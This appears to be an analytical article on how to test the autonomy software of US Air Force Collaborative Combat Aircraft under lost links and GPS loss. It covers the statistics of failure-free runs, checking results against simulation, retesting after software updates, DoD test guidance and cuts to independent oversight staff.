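Since the software-swap flights of early 2026, the CCA programme has moved on to flying with crewed fighters. In the summer, both types flew alongside fighters that did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of one YFQ-44A in flight. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot sent high-level orders and the drone's software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Anduril had said that this work had already gone through software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop and on-aircraft tests.

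In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled an unmanned FQ-44 in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). This went further than earlier flights in which F-22 pilots directed the MQ-20. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the first of these, over Nevada in October 2025. The Air Force publicly reported that the FQ-44 received its orders and responded as intended, but it did not publish delays, the number of lost messages or the drone's response to a broken link.

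A useful next test would be to cut the link at different points while a single order is being sent and acknowledged. If the drone receives "patrol this area" but its acknowledgement never reaches the F-22, the pilot may send the order again or give the task to another drone. If the link fails before the order arrives, the drone continues its previous task. The pilot's display looks the same in both cases. Repeating both cases with each vendor's software would show whether the products handle repeated orders in the same way and whether pilots can tell which case they are in.

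The programme's largest test so far is only beginning. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed on 3 December that CCAs had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for Emerald Flag, a large exercise led from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The official statement did not include a number, but Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that online flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flying roughly 1,785 miles to Tyndall, a nearby base. They note that the Air Force would have needed clearances for the trip, because the FAA restricts where uncrewed aircraft can fly, and that crewed aircraft surely accompanied the drones.

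A flight of that length would be a good chance to test GPS-free navigation software in the background. At 200 metres per second, the flight takes about four hours, long enough for nearly three of the 84-minute cycles in inertial error, and most of it could be straight. The Air Force has not disclosed whether the aircraft ran such a test.

Emerald Flag usually concentrates on networks and command systems, so the drones may encounter delayed or missing messages even if nobody causes them deliberately. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live test of the complete chain with older and newer fighters in one attack. He described the drones' part as small, and the technical questions he mentioned were basic, such as whether the radio works and whether the "target" button does what it should.

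Those questions belong to the first stage of a trial, when every input is working. The exercise may also include later stages, but outsiders may not find out. The Air Force told Minadeo (2026, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*) that it would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and would release limited details afterwards. As of 5 December, the Air Force had published no results from the exercise.

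## Deciding whether the evidence is enough and when to test again

Suppose the CCAs at Emerald Flag lose their links 20 times and respond correctly every time. Software that mishandles one lost link in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of doing the same. A buyer therefore needs to know how many correct responses are enough, and how long those results stay relevant once the software changes.

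### Counting clean runs

If a product fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p, the tester picks n so that a product with a rate of p or worse would rarely get that far. At 95 per cent confidence, "rarely" means at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

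| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small rates, n is roughly 3/p, so a claim ten times as strict takes ten times as many runs.

The 95 per cent describes the test, not the product, and means that a product with a 1 per cent failure rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a buyer tested twelve pairings of software and airframe that all had that failure rate, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one passed.

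One failure in 299 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. This bound is the value of p at which the chance of at most one failure in n runs, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, equals 0.05. Bringing it back below 1 per cent takes 473 runs in total, with no second failure. The tester has to choose between the 299-run and 473-run plans beforehand. Extending the test only after a failure gives the product a second chance to pass, so a product with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of about 5 per cent.

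Requiring zero failures also rejects some good products. A product that fails an average of once in 1,000 runs has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

### Runs that are nearly the same

The formula assumes that each run gives the software a new chance to fail. If the software has no randomness, replaying one recording 299 times counts as one run, and one clean run shows only that the failure rate is below 95 per cent.

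Most test sets fall between these extremes. Suppose 299 runs consist of 13 scenarios, each repeated with 23 random seeds. Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for grouped data:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With ρ = 0.5, the 299 runs count as about 25, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 11.

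Clean runs contain no failures from which to estimate ρ, but a tester can estimate it roughly from how close each run came to a limit. If that distance varies little between seeds of the same scenario but a lot between scenarios, extra seeds add little, and the computing time is better used on new scenarios.

The runs must also be a random sample from a stated mix of conditions. Covering arrays and fuzzing produce deliberately chosen cases, so 299 clean runs from them are useful evidence but don't support a 1 per cent bound.

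### Applying this to 2,160 combinations

The six-factor test matrix has 2,160 combinations, and 299 runs of each would take 645,840 runs. At 40 minutes a run, one computer working in real time would need 49 years. A hundred computers running ten times faster than real time would need 18 days. Flying the same programme at four runs per sortie would take more than 161,000 sorties, so it is possible only in simulation.

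Drawing 299 runs at random from the whole matrix requires much less testing, but it supports only a claim about the average failure rate. Those runs would have an 87 per cent chance of missing any given combination, even one that fails every time.

Sampling separately for each important claim is usually better. For combined GPS loss and lost link, each pairing of product and airframe has 45 combinations to sample from: three kinds of GPS loss, five sensor states and three mission phases. Drawing 299 runs for each of the nine pairings takes 2,691 runs, or about 75 days on one real-time computer. A combination that always failed would then go undetected only about one time in 800.

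### Combining simulation with flights

Suppose a product completes 2,995 simulated runs and 59 flights, drawn from the same cases, without a failure. The flights support a failure rate below 5 per cent. The simulated runs support a rate below 0.1 per cent, but only inside the simulator. Combining the flights and simulated runs into a total of 3,054 would assume that the simulator is perfect.

A tester can instead use flights to measure how often the simulator is wrong. Every real failure is either one that the simulator would also show or one that it would miss, so

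real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulator misses failures.

The second rate depends largely on the models of the aircraft, sensors and radios, so flights by several products can help estimate it. If 299 degraded flights by three products all end as the simulator predicted, the simulator misses failures in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A fourth product with 299 clean simulated runs then has an upper bound of 2 per cent on its failure rate before its first flight. Confidence in this bound is at least 90 per cent, because each of the two bounds behind it has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Ten times as many simulated runs would lower the combined bound only to 1.1 per cent.

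This assumes that the simulator is as accurate for the fourth product as for the other three. It may be less accurate if the new product turns harder or sends more messages, so the buyer should still test the product in flight, especially in conditions the others never flew in.

Counting each simulated run as a fraction of a flight, say a tenth, would let a vendor support almost any claim without flying, because 2,990 simulated runs would count as 299 flights. The fraction would also be hard to justify.

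The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for continuously validating simulations and statistically comparing them with physical tests. In fiscal 2025, the office rejected one test plan and one test master plan because there weren't enough resources to validate the simulations.

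### An assurance case

A low failure rate isn't useful evidence if the runs tested the wrong thing. An assurance case states a claim, the evidence for it, and why that evidence is enough. For example, the claim might be that any approved mission product leaves the area safely after losing both GPS and its data link.

The buyer first has to define the terms. "Approved" can mean an exact software version and its data files on a named airframe. "Leaves" can mean turning for home within the time limits the sample contract sets for the "isolated" mode. "Safely" can mean staying clear of the ground, other aircraft and closed airspace, then either landing with the fuel reserve intact or ending the flight in the unpopulated area chosen before take-off.

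The argument is that the aircraft will be safe if it detects both failures, leaves on time, avoids collisions on the way and ends its flight somewhere acceptable. Each part needs its own evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft detects both failures, in either order | 299 clean simulated runs per pairing, and flights with inputs switched off on board | A false GPS signal that passes every check |
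| It turns for home on time | The delay in every run, and a comparison of estimated and true position error | An error estimate that is too small |
| It stays clear of the ground and other aircraft | Range tracking, and route heights that allow for position error | A monitor that relies on the same wrong position |
| It ends the flight in an acceptable place | Fuel remaining in strong headwinds, and landings without GPS | A wind estimate that got worse after GPS failed |
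| All this is true of every approved product | Separate results for each pairing, and a register of approved versions | An update installed without new tests |

The sample contract puts the aircraft in "isolated" only after GPS positions fail their checks. If a false signal passes those checks, the aircraft will enter "lost link" instead and fly home using the wrong position. GPS loss includes false positions, so the evidence doesn't support the claim as worded. The buyer can add an independent position source and test it, or limit the claim to absent and poor GPS and record false GPS as an accepted risk.

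The people who write assurance cases usually want the product to pass, so they may look mainly for supporting evidence. Someone outside the vendor and the programme office should fill in the last column and be able to order extra tests.

### Findings that should block acceptance

The buyer should decide which findings would block acceptance before seeing any results, since it is tempting to explain away a failure when a delivery date is close. Reasonable ones include:

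- The aircraft hits the ground or another aircraft, or comes closer than the limit, in any required case.
- It chooses a contingency behaviour that the contract forbids, even if the flight ends safely.
- The reported mode doesn't match what the aircraft is doing.
- A failure remains unexplained, or the logs needed to explain it are missing.
- One wrong input can mislead both the mission software and the monitor that is supposed to catch its mistakes.
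- Trained crews forecast the lost-link behaviour no better than someone who always writes down the most common one.
- The tested software, data files or sensors differ from those the squadron will receive.

The last of these is common enough that DOT&E lists it among its reasons for judging tests inadequate or only partly adequate. In fiscal year 2025, the office found testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations.

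Other shortcomings, such as a slightly longer route home or a lower mission completion rate, can count towards a score without blocking acceptance. If a blocking failure has a clear cause, the vendor can fix it and retest, but the count of clean runs goes back to zero because the earlier runs tested different software.

### Unaffected airworthiness and unchanged behaviour

An engineer can support the claim that new mission software doesn't affect airworthiness by showing that the flight autonomy hasn't changed and still rejects dangerous requests from that software. To support the claim that behaviour is unchanged, the engineer needs matched runs of the old and new versions in which the aircraft makes the same choices at about the same times. The Air Force's claim for A-GRA covers only airworthiness.

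An aircraft's behaviour can change even if nobody changes its software. Under the 500-metre rule for GPS loss, fitting a much better accelerometer could delay the aircraft's departure by more than 20 minutes. That delay could surprise the crew even if the new part met every airworthiness requirement.

### Evidence from an older version

In the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026), an official says the open-systems approach lets the service "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet" fast enough to stay ahead of threats. But if a vendor releases a version every two weeks, the software will be about six versions newer by the end of a three-month flight campaign.

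Freezing the software until testing finishes would keep the evidence current, but it would also leave known faults in service. A buyer can instead work out how much of the older evidence still applies:

new version's failure rate ≤ old version's failure rate + rate at which the two versions behave differently.

Suppose the old version completed 59 clean flights, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 5 per cent. If the new version behaves the same way as the old one in 299 matched simulated runs, its upper bound is 6 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. This assumes the simulator would reveal any difference between them. If the vendor compares each release only with the one before, the bound rises by a percentage point each time and reaches 10 per cent after five releases. Comparing every release with the version that flew keeps the bound at 6 per cent.

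A product that draws random numbers will sometimes behave differently between runs of the same version, so the tester should also compare two sets of runs of the old version. Comparing the old and new versions suits only updates that aren't supposed to change degraded behaviour. If a vendor deliberately changes what happens after a lost link, the old flights provide little evidence about the new response.

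Squadrons should also keep the last fully tested version ready to reinstall. That version needs to be tested with the current interface and data files, because it may not work properly with newer ones.

### Which tests to repeat

A simple rule is to repeat every test unless someone has shown that its result doesn't depend on the changed part.

| Change | Repeat in simulation | Repeat in flight | Evidence that usually remains valid |
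|---|---|---|---|
| Mission software | All failure cases for that product on every airframe | A combined failure on each airframe, if any contingency behaviour changed | Measured sensor drift, link outages and aircraft limits |
| Airframe or flight autonomy | All failure cases on that airframe with every product | The full build-up, from no failure to combined failures | Results from other airframes |
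| Sensor | Every case in which a decision uses the sensor or an estimate based on it | The sensor's own failures, and drift without GPS if it affects navigation | Tests of unrelated messages |
| Interface | Missing fields, wrong units and late data in each changed message, then all failure cases for every pairing | One lost link and one combined failure on each airframe | Measured sensor drift and aircraft limits |

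A change to a data file, such as shortening the hold after a lost link, should count as a change to mission software and also calls for new forecast tests.

With two CCA airframes and six vendors, a change to one mission product affects two pairings, a change to one airframe affects six, and a change to the interface affects all twelve. At 299 runs per pairing, retesting one important claim takes 598 runs after a mission product change, 1,794 after an airframe change and 3,588 after an interface change. This is a good reason to revise the interface less often than the mission software.

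Vendors will often be right that an update is too small to justify all this testing. An independent engineer could approve a shorter list of tests for a particular update, but it should always include the 30 single-failure cases and the combined GPS and link cases. These run automatically, and a seemingly unrelated change can still delay a planner or alter a default value.

### What US guidance requires

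The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It lists several methods that suit mission autonomy, including fuzzing, combinatorial testing and differential testing, which compares similar products and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system goes outside its expected performance limits. This comes close to requiring the forecast tests that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

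The manual requires the programme manager to set criteria that trigger new tests after a system enters service. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as the system changes, for example when it gets new sensors or data feeds. It must also include a plan for spotting changes in the design or surroundings that may call for more testing. Test organisations must, as far as they can, automate regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. They must also support returning to an earlier version.

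These duties are sensible, but each programme has to set its own thresholds. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for it mature. If a vendor trained its mission software that way, a buyer couldn't rely on the manual for the learned part.

For armed systems, the 2023 Directive 3000.09 can also require further testing when the operating states change, and new approval when the algorithms change substantially. It is less clear how a programme would treat a longer timer in an existing degraded mode, although crews would notice the difference.

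The department has also published two guidebooks on developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being developed. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. DTE&A, the Pentagon office responsible for both, described the second as recommended practice for systems that act independently in contested environments, and called for repeated evaluation as their capabilities grow.

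In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes accounting for most weapons spending largely left out practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. One of these routes is the middle tier of acquisition, a faster path for prototypes and early fielding.

### Capacity for independent testing

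Neither of the main public oversight reports has a separate entry on CCA. DOT&E's latest annual report covers fiscal year 2025, which ended before the 2026 software-swap flights. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, individually assesses many aircraft programmes but not CCA. This leaves outsiders without an independent public evaluation of how the software handles failed inputs, though it doesn't show that the programme lacks oversight.

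DOT&E also has far fewer people than it did. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for authorised civilian posts:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts report a larger cut. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO as reporting a drop from 126 posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100. The table may leave out some posts, but by either count the office lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian posts.

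The number of programmes under its oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were under that oversight by February 2026. According to the letter, the reorganisation also ended contractor support, and staff lost access to the contractor's central store of test data for about two months.

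Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office slowed the delivery of weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes his order, which called some of the office's work "redundant, nonessential". GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For software that changes every few weeks, the loss of expertise may matter more than the loss of posts, because computers can run thousands of regression tests overnight but someone still has to judge whether a changed lost-link response is acceptable.

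MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a multi-day exercise at Creech in which the Air Force tried a quicker operational testing process with CCAs.

Public access to results has shrunk as well. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website, and Warren and Norcross write in their letter that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were gone by 31 July. An allied air force considering these products should therefore ask for a contract that gives it the raw test records and the right to run its own tests under degraded conditions on every new version.
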